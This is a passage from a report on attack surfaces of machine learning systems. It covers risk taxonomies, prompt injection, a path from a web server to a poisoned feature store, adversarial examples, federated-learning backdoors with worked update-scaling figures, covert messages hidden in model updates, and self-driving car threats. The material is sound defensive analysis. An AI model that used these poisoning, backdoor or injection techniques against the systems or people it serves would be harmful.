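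Many of these risks are not entry points. The top ten include overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, and results that nobody can reproduce. Both can happen without an attacker. In describing the attack surface, McGraw and colleagues name only three entry points: the deployed system, the engineering process and the data sources. They consider the deployed system the most straightforward to attack, but warn that data sources may be particularly easy to manipulate unnoticed.

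McGraw's group also believes that data is the most important thing to secure. Of the 69 risks tied to a component, 28 concern the first three components, which all deal with data before training, and only five concern inputs to the finished model. These counts only weakly support this belief because, as with Moshtari's concepts, they depend on how finely the group divided the list. The group complains that adversarial examples get too much attention, yet still ranks them first among the ten largest risks.

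Sven Herpig of Interface, a Berlin think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, wrote *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for governments as well as engineers. The paper divides building and using a model into six core stages: acquiring data, preparing it, choosing a method, training, improving the result, and running predictions. Most usefully for defenders, it notes that much of the attack surface may lie outside the operator's control, since third parties may supply the training data and anyone can change the objects that a camera sees. Herpig adds that it might be impossible to prove who put patches on a street to misdirect passing cars.

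*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) starts with the assets a company has to protect, and lists 15 based on a study of the machine learning platforms of Uber and Google. Several of these exist only in production, so a list drawn from laboratory work would leave them out. They include a feature store (a database of prepared inputs for training and prediction), a repository of finished models, and a service that monitors performance to show when a model needs retraining.

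Papernot's group lists steps in handling data, McGraw's lists components, Herpig lists stages of development and use, and Bitton's group lists assets. The table shows where an altered stop sign would appear in each list.

| Unit | Number | Where an altered stop sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Step in handling data | 4, plus training | Collection of input |
| Component | 9 | Inputs |
| Stage of development and use | 6 | Running predictions |
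| Asset | 15 | An attack on the model by someone who can manipulate what a sensor sees |

The 15 assets include neither the sign nor the camera. Bitton and colleagues put access to sensor data in a separate list of attacker capabilities. A defender needs the list of assets to decide what to protect and the list of capabilities to see where an attacker can get in.

A system with a shorter list of entry points can also be more exposed. In *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, a summary of his study, Herpig points out that an attacker cannot poison the data-acquisition stage of a model that learns only after deployment, because it has no such stage. But the model still learns from data, so an attacker can poison it through its ordinary input. Papernot and colleagues describe an anomaly detector that retrains regularly on recent observations, which lets an attacker keep inserting points that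 gradually shift the line between normal and suspicious. They conclude that learning during operation often makes poisoning easier.

A short entry for a stage doesn't mean that the stage is safe, since it may only have been studied less. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) matches seven kinds of attack to phases of the pipeline, from raw data collection to retraining, but most of the research it reviews concerns four of them: poisoning, evasion, model stealing and attacks on the learning algorithm.

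### NIST's classes

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition), separates predictive systems, which classify things or estimate numbers, from generative systems, which produce text, images and other content. It sorts attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the main classes are availability violations (making the system unusable), integrity violations (making it produce what the attacker wants), privacy compromises and supply-chain attacks. For generative systems, it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developers' restrictions on the model.

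The six attacker capabilities come closest to a list of entry points. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, the source code or the data that the model receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", restricts an attacker who can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. A defender can use these capabilities to work out what an attack requires. For example, an attacker who plants a backdoor through data must put the trigger into the training examples and later into an input, so keeping it out of either place defeats that version of the attack.

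The classes are less convenient for listing entry points because they are organized by the attacker's goals. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a language model disregard its developers' instructions. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, though the entry point in all four cases is the text that the model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a source such as a web page, which the model reads while working for somebody else, so every document the model can open is an entry point. The index of classes may also change, since NIST's web page for the taxonomy lists an error, dated June 2025, on the page where the index begins.

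Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional break-ins to general cybersecurity taxonomies. This keeps the subject manageable, but an attacker may need to break into a system to reach the training data.

### Ranking attacks by expert judgement

A defender with a list of 15 assets or 78 risks still has to decide which to address first. Bitton and colleagues describe 21 attack techniques and try to rank them with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns experts' pairwise comparisons into weights.

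They first arranged the factors that affect severity in a tree. Its main branches are what the attacker needs to have and know, and the attack's impact, complexity, and performance. The experts compared only items at the same level of the tree. For example, they judged which is harder for an attacker to obtain, data similar to the training data or control over what a sensor sees, and by how much on a nine-level scale. Comparing 11 kinds of access with one another would take 55 questions, but the tree splits them into groups of five and six, so an expert needs only 10 + 15 questions within the groups and one between them.

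Suppose an expert considers the model file three times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data twice as hard as sensor access. The three weights are then in the ratio 6:2:1, or 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the expert also says the model file is only twice as hard to obtain as sensor access, the answers conflict, because the first two imply a factor of six. Bitton and colleagues measured such conflicts with a consistency ratio and asked experts to revise their answers if it exceeded 0.1.

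Eight experts completed the questionnaire. They agreed strongly, with a Kendall's W of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged the deployed model file the hardest thing to obtain and sensor access one of the easiest. The most severe techniques in the resulting ranking were two kinds of evasion that require only the model's decisions, and copying a model by querying it. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training set.

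The eight experts agreed with each other, but nobody compared their ranking with actual attacks. Poisoning's low rank also depends on who can write to the training data. McGraw and colleagues note that access controls are not really feasible for public data sources. If a company trains its model on text from the web, an attacker may be able to add to the training set by publishing a page. In federated learning, every client contributes to training by design.

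### From a web server to the training data

A severity score does not account for the network around a model, so Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that finds how an attacker could move through a network. The analyst enters facts, such as which programs run on which machines and which connections the firewalls allow, along with rules about what an attacker gains when certain facts hold. Under one ordinary rule, for example, an attacker who can reach a program with a suitable flaw can run code on its machine. MulVAL chains these rules into an attack graph, a map of every route to a chosen goal.

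Without the extension, MulVAL treats a training file like any other file. The extension adds rules for how an attacker who alters a training file can change a model's behavior on a different machine. In the demonstration, a company has a public web server, a public prediction service and an internal feature store that holds the training data. The attacker wants the model to misclassify an input, and one attack path is as follows.

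1. The attacker connects to the web server from the internet.
2. A flaw in the server's Apache software lets the attacker run code on it.
3. The inner firewall allows the web server to connect to the feature store, so the attacker can now reach that too.
4. The feature store has an SQL injection flaw, which means that it executes database commands hidden in ordinary requests. The attacker uses it to alter the training data.
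5. The company retrains the model every hour, so the next version learns from the altered data. The attacker then submits the input that this version gets wrong.

The attacker works out the alterations beforehand on a substitute model trained on similar data.

Three steps on the first path depend on exploiting a weakness, and Bitton and colleagues put their likelihoods at 0.71 for Apache, 0.61 for the feature store and 0.35 for the poisoning. They multiply the three to get 0.15, then multiply by an impact of 0.66 for a risk of 0.10. On the second path, the attacker uses the prediction service as a customer would and searches for an input that the model gets wrong. That path has an impact of 0.33 and only one uncertain step, with a likelihood of about 0.6. Its risk is therefore higher, at 0.20, so the company should deal with it first.

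The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The likelihoods for ordinary software flaws are weights from CVSS, a standard scoring system, not measured frequencies. For attacks on the model, the printed formula assigns a likelihood of 0.71 to attacks that perform poorly and 0.35 to those that perform well, but the worked example assigns 0.35 to the poisoning attack, which performs poorly. The example is probably right, since a less effective attack should be less likely to succeed. But an analyst who followed the formula would get the same risk, 0.20, for both paths.

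The graph is more useful than the scores. The company can break the longer path by patching Apache, blocking the connection to the feature store, fixing the injection flaw or checking new data before retraining, but none of these repairs affects the customer who queries the prediction service. *Attacks on ML Systems* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states that risk-analysis methods for enterprise software are widely recognised as no longer very suitable for machine learning. In this example, the older method works well for the break-in and needs new rules only once the attacker reaches the training data.

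### Inputs that cannot be closed

A prediction service must accept inputs to be useful, so a company can't close this entry point as it would an unused port. Vassilev and colleagues note that black-box attackers work through interfaces that are open for normal use.

Ordinary software has the same problem to some extent. The photography club has to keep its upload form open so members can share pictures, but a single length check can reject every overlong file name. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which pictures show a stop sign, so developers train a model to recognise one.

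The standard definition of an adversarial example includes the requirement that the input be valid. Papernot and colleagues give a version in which the attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ to an input $x$ such that

$$h(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in D$$

Here $h$ is the model, $l$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $D$ is the set of permissible inputs. The second condition means that the altered picture is still a valid image, so it will pass a check on size or format.

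A quick way to find such a change is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ measures the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. Suppose a simple model adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by only 0.01 in the right direction shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the label. Real networks are more complicated, but Papernot and colleagues report that one with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way.

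High test accuracy does not rule this out. Accuracy is an average over inputs like those in the test set, so a model can be wrong about many inputs that almost never occur naturally without losing much accuracy. An attacker can deliberately choose those inputs.

Ordinary software differs in this respect, but the difference rules out only part of Howard's advice. He also told engineers to give fewer untrusted users access and to limit the damage those users could do, and a defender can still do both for an input that has to stay open. In the terms of the Manadhata-Wing metric, the entry point remains, but an attacker does less damage with more effort.

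Requiring an account and limiting queries slows some attacks. An attacker who cannot see the model's weights may estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the output. Doing this one pixel at a time for a 10,000-pixel picture takes at least 10,000 queries for a single step, or at least 100 days at 100 queries a day, although practical attacks need fewer queries. Query limits are much less effective against an attacker who trains a substitute model on similar data, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Bitton and colleagues note that such attacks require very few queries to the target.

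McGraw and colleagues suggest logging queries and reviewing the log for leaks of confidential information, though they warn that the log can become a privacy risk. They also advise care with confidence scores, which help an attacker see whether a change to the input is working. However, withholding the scores prevents honest users from telling a confident prediction from an uncertain one. It also does not stop attacks that need only the model's decision, which Bitton's experts ranked among the most severe.

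Training data offers more room for control, because a company can often choose its suppliers, track changes to its datasets and look for outliers before training. Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical result on how much this matters. If an attacker can alter a fraction $\beta$ of the training data, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ unless

$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

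A model can be guaranteed 90% accuracy only if the attacker controls no more than about 9% of the data, and 99% accuracy only if the attacker controls no more than about 1%. A company that cannot trace a tenth of its data therefore has no guarantee of even 90% accuracy. A model can be unsafe even below these limits, because a backdoor can leave its accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Finally, a defender can restrict what happens after the model produces an output. A language model that summarises web pages may read hidden instructions in them, but it can do far less harm if it has no access to email or a command line. Herpig suggests requiring a person to approve certain decisions before the system acts on them. That is practical for a loan or a medical diagnosis, but a car approaching a stop sign has to brake without waiting for approval. For sensor input, McGraw and colleagues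 recommend combining sensors of different designs, because an attacker would find it harder to control them all. This helps more with detecting pedestrians, which radar can also do, than with reading signs, which it cannot.

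## Lists of entry points for federated learning

Training examples in a federated system stay with the clients, so the server has to accept updates based on data that the operator cannot check for outliers. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López et al., 2022) considers this one of the method's weak points. The server and clients also exchange models in every round, so attackers can intercept, alter or study the models long before the finished one goes into use.

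*A Taxonomy of Attacks on Federated Learning* (Jere, Farnan and Koushanfar, 2020) describes federated learning as private by design but "fraught with innumerable attack surfaces". In this report's terms, a federated system has one attack surface with many entry points. Several groups have tried to classify the attacks on it, and their lists differ greatly in length.

### What four surveys list

Abad and colleagues describe the attack surface by phase. During training, an attacker can poison a client's data, intercept or change the models that clients and server exchange, or interfere with the aggregator. When people use the model, an attacker can send it misleading inputs or study its outputs for traces of the training data. The two phases overlap because clients can use the model before training has finished.

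The lists then group attacks by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, similar to the classes NIST uses for predictive systems. Poisoning violates integrity or availability. Membership inference violates confidentiality, because the attacker learns whether a specific record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, is mainly of interest to outsiders, since clients already receive the model.

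Abad's group matches seven types of defence to these attacks. Cryptography and differential privacy protect confidentiality. Against attacks on integrity and availability, the server can discard suspicious updates, combine updates using a rule that limits the influence of outliers (robust aggregation), prune harmful neurons from the trained model, or generate artificial data to audit the updates. Clients can also include adversarial examples in their training. A chart shows how often researchers tested each defence against each attack, but not how well the defences worked. None of the attack papers in the review tested its attack against pruning.

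Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues first divide attacks by goal: changing the model or learning private information. They then classify attacks on the model by four criteria with two values each: whether the attack happens during training or while the model is in use, whether it aims to cause a specific error or general damage, whether it poisons the training data or the model update, and whether it takes one round or several. These criteria give 16 combinations, but only the eight during training make sense, because after training there are no training data or updates left to poison.

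For privacy attacks, they specify what a client, the server or an outsider can see, much as Abad's group does. They add that the server knows which clients took part in the round and which labels those clients hold, and may know how large their datasets are.

The lists group defences by whether they run on the server, on the client or in the channel between them, which shows a defender whose software has to change. Differential privacy appears under both server and client. It adds random noise so that no single record makes much difference to the result. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a number that sets the limit. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Clients have to trust the server with their exact updates unless they add the noise themselves before sending. In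 both cases, the noise makes the model less accurate.

*Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2022) classifies seven kinds of attack by phase (training or prediction), by attacker (local worker, central server or outsider) and by the property violated. Earlier surveys had used these three classifications separately. The paper also lists threats at each step of a training round. A malicious server can corrupt the initial model, a participant can corrupt its local model, an eavesdropper can steal or alter models in transit, and the server can try to reconstruct participants' data from their uploads.

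Chen's group lists six privacy defences, with the attacks each one addresses and its main drawback. One is secure multi-party computation, in which participants calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. The group considers it unsuitable for large federations because of the computing and communication it requires. They conclude that no single defence handles every attack.

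*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) has the longest list, with ten types of security attack, and covers privacy in a separate taxonomy. It labels each type by whether it has a specific target, the phase it affects, the attacker's intent, whether the attacker is an insider, and whether one action is enough. Three of the types disrupt the training schedule: jamming the radio link, deliberately sending updates late (straggling), and leaving at a critical moment (dropout). The other surveys do not list these three as attacks.

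Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest defences for each type. If clients are jammed, the server can combine the updates that arrive without waiting for the rest. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many fake clients, so the server can penalise clients whose updates are suspiciously alike.

Some of their labels are doubtful. In their table, they attribute attacks with generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic fake data, to outsiders. But their text describes an attacker posing as an ordinary client and cites research in which any internal client can start such an attack. They also define intent as either malicious or exploitative, but label four of the ten types "disruptive".

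### The training round as a table

The table follows one round of federated learning, from a client's data to the model in use. "As a technique" means that a paper describes what an attacker does at an entry point but does not treat that point as a place to defend.

| Entry point | Who could control it | What they could do there | Abad and colleagues | Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues |
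|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client data | The client, or anyone whose material it collects | Change labels, plant a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local training code | The client | Change settings, enlarge the update, skip the training | As a technique | As a technique | As a technique | As a technique |
| Update in transit | Someone on the network | Read, alter or block it | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
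| Aggregation server | Its operator or an intruder | Infer clients' data, distort the average | Yes | For privacy attacks | Yes | Not among the ten security attacks |
| Broadcast model | The server, or a client that receives it | Corrupt or withhold it, search it for private data, take it without contributing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Deployed model | Anyone who can query it | Mislead it, copy it, infer training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

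An attacker can poison a client's training data without controlling the client. Abad and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a correctly labelled but subtly altered example online and waits for someone to collect it. Because the client that trains on it is honest, checking the client's identity does not prevent the attack.

The row for local training code is the weakest. All four groups describe a client that tampers with its own training, for example by changing the learning rate or submitting arbitrary numbers. But the same company often writes the training code for every phone in a federation. An attacker who altered that code before distribution would control all the clients at once, without recruiting or faking any of them.

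An attacker can exploit the broadcast model by withholding it. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe a technique called client isolation, in which a malicious server stops sending the shared model to one client. The client then keeps training on only its own examples, so its model memorises more of them and its next update reveals more about them. A defender who checks only whether messages have been altered would miss this attack.

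The six rows describe horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different facts about the same people and each holds part of the model, so they must exchange partial results for every prediction. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that Pang and other researchers attacked this exchange by finding inputs that let one partner dominate the joint prediction. A dishonest partner in a fraud-detection system might use such an input to get a fraudulent transaction approved. A vertical system therefore needs a seventh row for the partner's partial result.

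### One backdoor under several schemes

Abad and colleagues describe a backdoor by Bagdasaryan and other researchers that shows how much the schemes differ. The attacker controls one client and labels its pictures of white-striped cars as birds. The attacker wants the shared model to make the same mistake but still recognise other cars.

Averaging would normally dilute one client's contribution, so the attacker also enlarges the update. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues show why this works. Let $G^{t-1}$ be the current shared model, $L_i^t$ the model that client $i$ trains from it, $n$ the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. With equal weight for every client, the next shared model is

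$$G^{t} = G^{t-1} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(L_i^{t} - G^{t-1}\right)$$

Late in training, honest clients hardly change the model, so their terms are close to zero. If the attacker multiplies its own change by $n/\eta$, this cancels the factor in front of the sum, and the new shared model is approximately the attacker's model.

Suppose ten clients take part, $\eta$ is 1, one weight is 0.40 and the attacker wants it to be 0.70. If the attacker returns 0.70, the shared weight moves only to 0.43. If it returns 3.40, a change of 3.00 instead of 0.30, the shared weight becomes 0.70. The attacker needs to know how many clients are taking part, but can estimate this by trying different factors and watching how the shared model changes.

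In Abad's scheme, this is a targeted attack by an insider during training. The backdoor is "semantic" because its trigger is something already in the pictures, not a pattern the attacker adds. The attack counts as model poisoning because the attacker enlarges the update; otherwise it would count as data poisoning.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues would also call it a targeted attack in training, carried out in one round. They are less clear about what the attacker poisons. In their experiments, they flip labels and enlarge the resulting updates in the same way, but they call the attack data poisoning. The two surveys therefore put the same two actions into opposite classes.

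In Chen's scheme, a local worker carries out the attack during training, and the attack violates integrity. It could be classified as either data or model poisoning, since the attacker alters both the data and the model. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate type, carried out by a malicious insider who participates continuously. The "continuous" label does not fit an attack that can succeed in a single round, though they say that their labels describe the typical form and that attackers can mix methods.

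Xie et al. (2024) sort attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data. Their data-to-model class is limited to attacks that tamper with the data alone, so a backdoor attack falls outside it if the attacker also enlarges the model update.

The attack's category affects which defence a reader looks up. A reader who finds it under data poisoning may look for ways to clean the training data, which the server never sees, while one who finds it under model poisoning will look for ways to limit updates. In the example, a server that caps each client's change at 0.30 brings the shared weight back to 0.43. The cap limits the attacker to an ordinary client's influence, although the attacker's client still trains on the wrong labels.

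### Places, techniques and attackers

The surveys' lists contain different kinds of things. Abad's description of the attack surface lists places where an attack can happen. Chen's seven kinds of attack are techniques, grouped by who might use them. The ten types in the 2025 survey are a mixture. For example, a generative network is a tool for making poisoned data, a Sybil attack is a way to multiply attackers, and free-riding, in which a client takes the shared model without doing its share of the training, is mostly a motive.

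Eight of those ten types reach the server through one entry point, the client's update. Data poisoning, model poisoning, generative networks, Sybil attacks, backdoors and free-riding all produce updates that differ from those from honest clients. Straggling delays the update, and dropout keeps it from arriving. The other two types are jamming, which attacks the channel, and evasion, which attacks the model in use. The list of ten attacks therefore covers fewer entry points than the table of six.

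The longer list is still useful because different techniques need different defenses. For example, a defender who caps the size of updates is still exposed to late ones, and a time limit would not stop a backdoor. Defenders need the list of places to see what is exposed and the list of techniques to decide how to protect each place.

Papers also define "Byzantine" differently. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use it for a broad category that includes poisoning, Sybil attacks and backdoors. Chen and colleagues use it for a single kind of attack on availability, in which a participant uploads arbitrary data to ruin the model. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use it for the most extreme untargeted attacks, in which clients send random updates or train on randomly altered data. A claim that a product resists Byzantine attacks might therefore cover backdoors under the first definition, but not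 under the other two.

The classification of free-riders also varies. Abad and colleagues list them as attackers who target availability, while Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues group them with untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues leave them out of the list of attacks and discuss them as a problem of fair rewards.

New surveys keep adding ways to sort the same material. *Threats and defenses in the federated learning life cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) organises it by life cycle. *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026) proposes a four-dimensional scheme that links attackers' goals, the layers they target and the defences. These links are more useful than another list of names if the layers are defined precisely enough that two people would place a given attack in the same layer.

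### What falls between the rows

Clients have to register before the first round, and an attacker who wants to run many fake clients gets in at this step. The surveys discuss this mainly under Sybil attacks, not as an entry point. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention two controls that apply to registration, managing identities and limiting how many new clients can join in each round.

An update also includes the client's own count of its training examples, which the server cannot check and will overlook if it examines only the weights. Abad and colleagues mention a free-rider who trains on a small dataset and claims to have used a large one.

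Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe an attack in which malicious clients use model updates to send each other secret messages. One client slightly alters a few agreed weights, the server averages the updates and broadcasts the model, and another client reads the message from the result. The survey classes this as an attack that changes the model's behaviour, although the attackers want any change to go unnoticed. In the terms of the Manadhata-Wing metric, the update is an entry point and the broadcast model is an exit point.

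The lists also contain little about how defences interfere with one another. Many robust aggregation rules compare individual updates. Krum, for example, selects the update closest to its neighbours. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the combined result, so a server that adopts it to protect confidentiality can no longer run Krum in the ordinary way. Chen and colleagues recognise this conflict between robustness and privacy, but discuss it as a direction for research. Their table of defences lists secure multi-party computation without mentioning that it can hide a poisoned update.

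### The framework software

Most teams build a federated system with a framework, a package that handles registration, messages, training and aggregation. Chen and colleagues name Google's TensorFlow Federated, PySyft and WeBank's FATE. In 2022 they focused mainly on which privacy methods these frameworks supported, and they regarded PySyft as the only one of the three that could run differential privacy or secure multi-party computation in real applications.

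The framework is also software that receives data from untrusted clients. Each update arrives as a string of bytes, which the server must convert into numbers before it can apply an aggregation rule. A flaw in that conversion could let an attacker run commands on the server before robust aggregation begins. Python's pickle format, often used to store models, carries this risk because loading a pickle file can run code. An attacker who gained control of the server this way would not need to poison any training examples and could read clients' updates and choose the next broadcast model.

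The Manadhata-Wing metric works well here because the method that receives the message is an ordinary entry point. An engineer can lower the method's score by requiring a login, using a message format that stores only numbers, and running the receiving program under an account with few rights. None of these measures involves machine learning, which may be why surveys of machine learning attacks contain little about them.

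The surveys come close to discussing software flaws. Chen and colleagues name three sources of vulnerability: insecure channels, malicious clients and central servers that are not robust or secure enough. The last could include a flaw in the server's software, but they don't discuss one. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues mention attacks that exploit how developers have implemented the system, then restrict their survey to insiders who follow or abuse the training procedure. Abad and colleagues record which framework each experiment used, along with details such as the dataset.

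Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that 12 of 16 surveys omit practical matters such as frameworks and applications. Their comparison contains 15 earlier surveys, of which eight do not cover frameworks and four cover them partially, so the figure of 12 seems to combine the two groups. A survey counts as covering frameworks if it discusses them, whether or not it looks for flaws in them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list ten types of security attack themselves, none of which is an attack on the framework's code.

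Such gaps are likely because the federated learning surveys draw on academic papers, while software flaws usually become public through vendors' advisories and the CVE list, which Moshtari and colleagues used for their model of ordinary software. An operator who wants to know about flaws in a framework also has to follow its advisories and check them against the installed version.

### What published attacks can establish

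A list drawn from the literature can show engineers which entry points researchers have used to demonstrate attacks. This helps an engineer who has protected the channel and the server but never considered that an honest client might collect poisoned data. If several surveys list an entry point that the design doesn't address, the engineer has good reason to examine it.

A list of entry points compiled from a literature search cannot prove that no others exist, because it contains only what the search found. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues ran 59 queries, screened 2,002 papers and kept 217 with an impact score above 5. Their queries included "federated learning data poisoning" and "federated learning backdoor attacks". Such searches work well for attacks that already have a name, but they could easily miss a new attack that its discoverers called something else, or one described in a paper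 that few people had cited.

Abad and colleagues included only papers with experiments. This excludes speculation but favours attacks that researchers can simulate. A researcher can test a poisoned update on one computer and measure the drop in the model's accuracy. Bribing a server administrator is much harder to test this way, though it may be easier for a real attacker.

The number of papers on an attack does not measure how often it occurs. Poisoning dominates the papers that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024, which shows what researchers were working on. The survey's "real-world examples" of Byzantine attacks include biased data in healthcare applications, but it gives no hospital, date or damage. Chen and colleagues removed the data-auditing phase from their classification because most attacks occur in the later phases. If researchers have simply studied the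 earlier phase less, the classification omits entry points because of a gap in the research.

Which entry points matter most depends on the federation. Fake clients are a serious concern for a keyboard app that anyone can install, but ten hospitals that have signed contracts would notice an extra member. For the hospitals, a careless administrator at one member or a flaw in the shared framework may matter more.

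## Lists of entry points for self-driving vehicles

A six-row table can describe most of a round of federated learning, which involves two kinds of participant and a few messages. A self-driving car is harder to describe this way because it exchanges data with satellites, phones, traffic lights, map servers and repair workshops, and an attacker who controls one component may be able to reach others through it. Analysts therefore usually draw a diagram of the system before they list its entry points. Carmakers need a diagram like this anyway for the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) that their industry's security standard requires.

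### A plan made for attack surface analysis

*A Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Reference Architecture for Attack Surface Analysis* (Maple, Bradbury and colleagues, 2019) presents a reference architecture, which is a generic plan that an analyst fills in with the parts of a particular system. For instance, the analyst might replace the box marked "sensors" with a lidar, a satellite receiver and four tyre pressure gauges.

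Maple's group lists seven viewpoints from which such plans can show a system: what the components do (functional), how they interact (communication), how engineers have built them (implementation), the physical objects, the information handled, the expected use, and the organisations involved. The group found ARC-IT, a large US transport architecture, too complex for security work, partly because it describes the same information flows in more than one viewpoint. They kept the functional and communication viewpoints, reasoning that an attacker needs to know what a car does and how to interact with it.

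The plan has four parts: the vehicle, the devices in or around it (such as phones and keys), the "edge" (computers near the road, such as roadside units and smart parking garages) and the cloud. The vehicle has eleven components: wireless communications, physical ports, internal communications, sensors, data storage, data analysis, the energy system, actuation (brakes, steering, locks), logging, infotainment and the human controls.

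The lists give example attacks for each component, including some that would be easy to overlook. Tyre pressure sensors report by radio without authentication, so an attacker can fake a flat-tyre warning and make the driver stop. A device that looks like a USB stick can destroy the car's electronics with a high-voltage discharge. If a passenger forgets a phone in an automated taxi, the phone's tracking service may reveal the taxi's journeys without any attack on the taxi.

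To find routes through the plan, the analyst names the attacker's goal, picks the component that the attacker must ultimately control and lists the possible entry points. The analyst then works out the paths from each entry point to that component and deletes those that this attacker lacks the means to follow. This produces an attack tree with the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. The goals and means must come from a separate threat model, which Maple and colleagues leave to other methods. They point to Intel's library of 22 kinds of attacker, which Dominic and colleagues had cut to seven for vehicles, including the thief, the mechanic and the foreign government.

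Maple and colleagues tried the plan on a garage where cars park themselves, a case that Dominic's group had already analysed. They found five of the earlier threats again, such as blinding a range sensor to cause a crash, and added five more. In one new threat, an attacker uses a fake roadside unit with a strong signal to get between the cars and the cloud, then sends too many cars into the garage. In another, someone covers the sensor that detects whether a space is free. Two of the new threats concern the garage's mains power and indoor positioning, which the earlier example did not include. A plan with more parts will nearly always yield more threats, so the longer list shows that the new plan is broader, but not how many of the threats matter.

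### From a Wi-Fi hotspot to the internal network

Their other case is an attack that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent carried out on Tesla cars. It passes through five components on the plan.

1. **Communications.** The cars joined a familiar, unprotected Wi-Fi hotspot by default and opened a web page. The researchers set up a hotspot with the same name and a stronger signal, so the car connected to theirs and they could redirect its traffic.
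2. **Infotainment.** They combined several flaws in the car's browser to run their own code.
3. **Operating system.** The browser could do little to the rest of the car, so they had to gain higher privileges.
4. **Data storage.** Files they could now read included debugging information that explained how to upgrade firmware, the software built into a component. They used it to install firmware of their own.
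5. **Internal communications.** The new firmware could read, send and block messages on the car's internal network, called the CAN bus.

Even then, the car refused to open its trunk while moving, until the researchers found a way to block certain messages on the bus.

The operating system and the CAN bus do not appear on the plan. Maple and colleagues regard them as implementation details and add them as "virtual" components that interact with all the others. This keeps the plan readable but makes the last step of the method harder. If every component interacts with the bus, the plan contains a path from every component to the brakes. To delete the false paths, an analyst must know how a particular car separates its infotainment from its brakes, but Maple and colleagues note that manufacturers are generally unwilling to release their source code.

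The Tencent researchers found their attack chain before anyone drew it as an attack tree, but the tree is more useful for finding substitutes for steps in the chain. Infotainment systems also play files from untrusted sources, so an attacker might get in through a specially made music or video file instead of the browser. Fixing the browser would leave that route open. Tesla also introduced code signing, which makes the car reject software that the manufacturer has not approved. This blocks the firmware step however the attacker got in. The tree shows why a barrier on a step shared by several routes is more valuable than one on a single branch.

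### STRIDE on two links

Maple's plan shows where an attacker might go, and analysts often use Microsoft's six STRIDE categories to identify what the attacker might do there. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, define the categories as spoofing (using a false identity), tampering (altering stored or transmitted data), repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining the right to do something unauthorised).

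An analyst considers what each category would mean for one link at a time. The table shows the results for the connection between a lidar and the driving computer, and for a V2X warning from another car.

| Category | Lidar to driving computer | Warning from another car |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another device on the car's network poses as the lidar | A roadside transmitter poses as a car braking ahead |
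| Tampering | Someone changes the distances in a message on its way | Someone changes the location in a genuine warning |
| Repudiation | After a crash, nobody can prove which readings the lidar sent | The sender of a false warning denies sending it |
| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper on the network records the car's surroundings | An eavesdropper follows the car by its broadcasts |
| Denial of service | A flood of messages or a blinding laser stops usable readings | A jammer blocks the warning |
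| Elevation of privilege | A malformed reading exploits a flaw in the receiving program | A malformed message gives its sender control of the modem |

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses STRIDE to list 42 threats to a self-driving car: 17 under tampering, seven each under spoofing and denial of service, six under information disclosure and five under elevation of privilege. It lists none under repudiation, so the two cells in that row of the table have no counterpart in its list. Maple and colleagues, however, describe a repudiation threat in which an attacker who reaches the car's diagnostics could rewrite the record needed to explain its decisions after a collision.

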